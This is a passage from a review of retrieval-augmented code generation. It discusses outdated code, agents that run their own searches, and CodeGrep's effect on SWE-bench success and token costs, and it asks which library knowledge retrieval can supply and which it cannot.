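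Outdated code is hard for a search to exclude because it looks just like current code. A project halfway through an upgrade will contain both the old call and the new one, often with more examples of the old. Some systems, such as Repoformer, skip the search when the model seems confident (*CARET*, 2026). That saves time on familiar code, but a model can be confident about a call that was correct two versions ago, and the system would then skip a search it needed. *CARET* proposes instead comparing the programs the model writes from different retrieved contexts to decide which context to trust.

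### Agents that search for themselves

A system that retrieves once has to predict what the model will need, while a coding agent can search, read a file, notice an unfamiliar function and search again. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) points out that an agent works on the current files, so it has no index to go out of date, and that it can follow an exact name from a class to its parent. Similarity search finds only approximate matches. But everything the agent reads takes up space in its input. To limit this, a main agent can plan the work and send other agents to explore, so that it receives their findings without all the files they opened.

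Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built SchrodingerRepo, measured in *CodeGrep* what retrieval adds when an agent can already search. They ran an agent based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SWE-bench Verified, and in some runs they listed likely files in its prompt before it started. The lists came from BM25, a standard word-matching method; Jina, which compares numerical representations of meaning; or CodeGrep, a model they trained to search repositories. Precision is the share of listed files that were relevant, and it was measured on a separate set of tasks.

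| Files suggested by | Precision | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.445 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 0.677 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

Good suggestions from CodeGrep made the agent cheaper to run but hardly changed how many tasks it solved. The agent solved six more of the 500 tasks with CodeGrep than without it, and that gain may be due to chance. It solved 96 tasks both ways, 39 only with CodeGrep and 33 only without it. If the suggestions made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Two earlier versions of CodeGrep also scored slightly above the baseline, which is mild evidence of a real effect.

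The evidence for token savings is stronger. On the 96 tasks solved both with and without CodeGrep, CodeGrep reduced token use by 15%. In one Django bug, the unaided agent searched for `oauth2`, a word from the bug report that appears nowhere in Django, and gave up after 74 actions. With three suggested files, the agent fixed the bug in 15 actions.

The researchers conclude that this agent tends to fail at writing the fix rather than at finding the right files. This may not be true of every agent, since the leaderboard entries that Wu and colleagues studied often failed by looking for the bug in the wrong place. The researchers also propose that suggestions start to help once their precision passes a threshold somewhere between 0.45 and 0.68. Three search methods are too few to establish a threshold, particularly as the methods differ in other ways.

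There is little direct evidence on which kind of search an agent should use. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) found that agents generally answered more accurately with grep, a tool that finds exact text, than with a search by meaning. But the scores depended heavily on the software around the model, and the 116 questions were about past conversations rather than code. Exact search might do even better on code, where a function's name is spelled the same way everywhere, or worse when a bug report and the code use different words for the same thing.

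An agent's ability to search doesn't help if nothing prompts it to search, as when an outdated call still runs. For this kind of error, a system that always supplies the current interface could be safer than an agent that decides for itself whether to look it up.

### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

Retrieval works best when the model lacks a particular fact, such as a function's name, the order of its arguments or a project's conventions. The model can already write function calls, so it can pick the right function from one good example. Such facts account for much of what is unfamiliar in an ordinary company's codebase, which mostly uses common methods under private names.

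Retrieval works less well when the unfamiliar part is how to compute something. A few lines can describe an interface, but the documentation for ndonnx didn't stop models from combining arrays of mismatched shapes. In the esoteric languages, solved examples hardly helped, but working helper code helped two of the three weaker agents a great deal, because it does some of the unfamiliar computation for the model.

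Retrieved context can make up for a model's unfamiliarity with names and interfaces. Codex wrote code for an unfamiliar organisation as well with retrieved examples as with examples from that organisation, and retrieval nearly doubled GPT-3.5's score in new repositories. But complete information is not always enough, because GLM-4-Plus failed 44% of the ndonnx tasks even when its prompt described every necessary function.

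In these results, a library's absence from the training data matters much less once its interface is in the prompt, so distance from the training data depends on the prompt as well as the task. But closeness still affects how well a model uses what it reads. An interface that resembles a well-known one may be harder to use correctly than one that resembles nothing, because the model can write code for the familiar interface instead. A company designing a private library could avoid some of these errors by reusing NumPy's names only where the behaviour is the same.

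The successes support the procedural view, since reading a description of an unknown function and calling it correctly is a general skill applied to new material. The failures show that these models were weak at keeping track of conditions that hold across several calls. Running the code and keeping notes fixed many of those failures without changing the weights, which suggests that the models often had the necessary skill but needed to see what went wrong before they could apply it.
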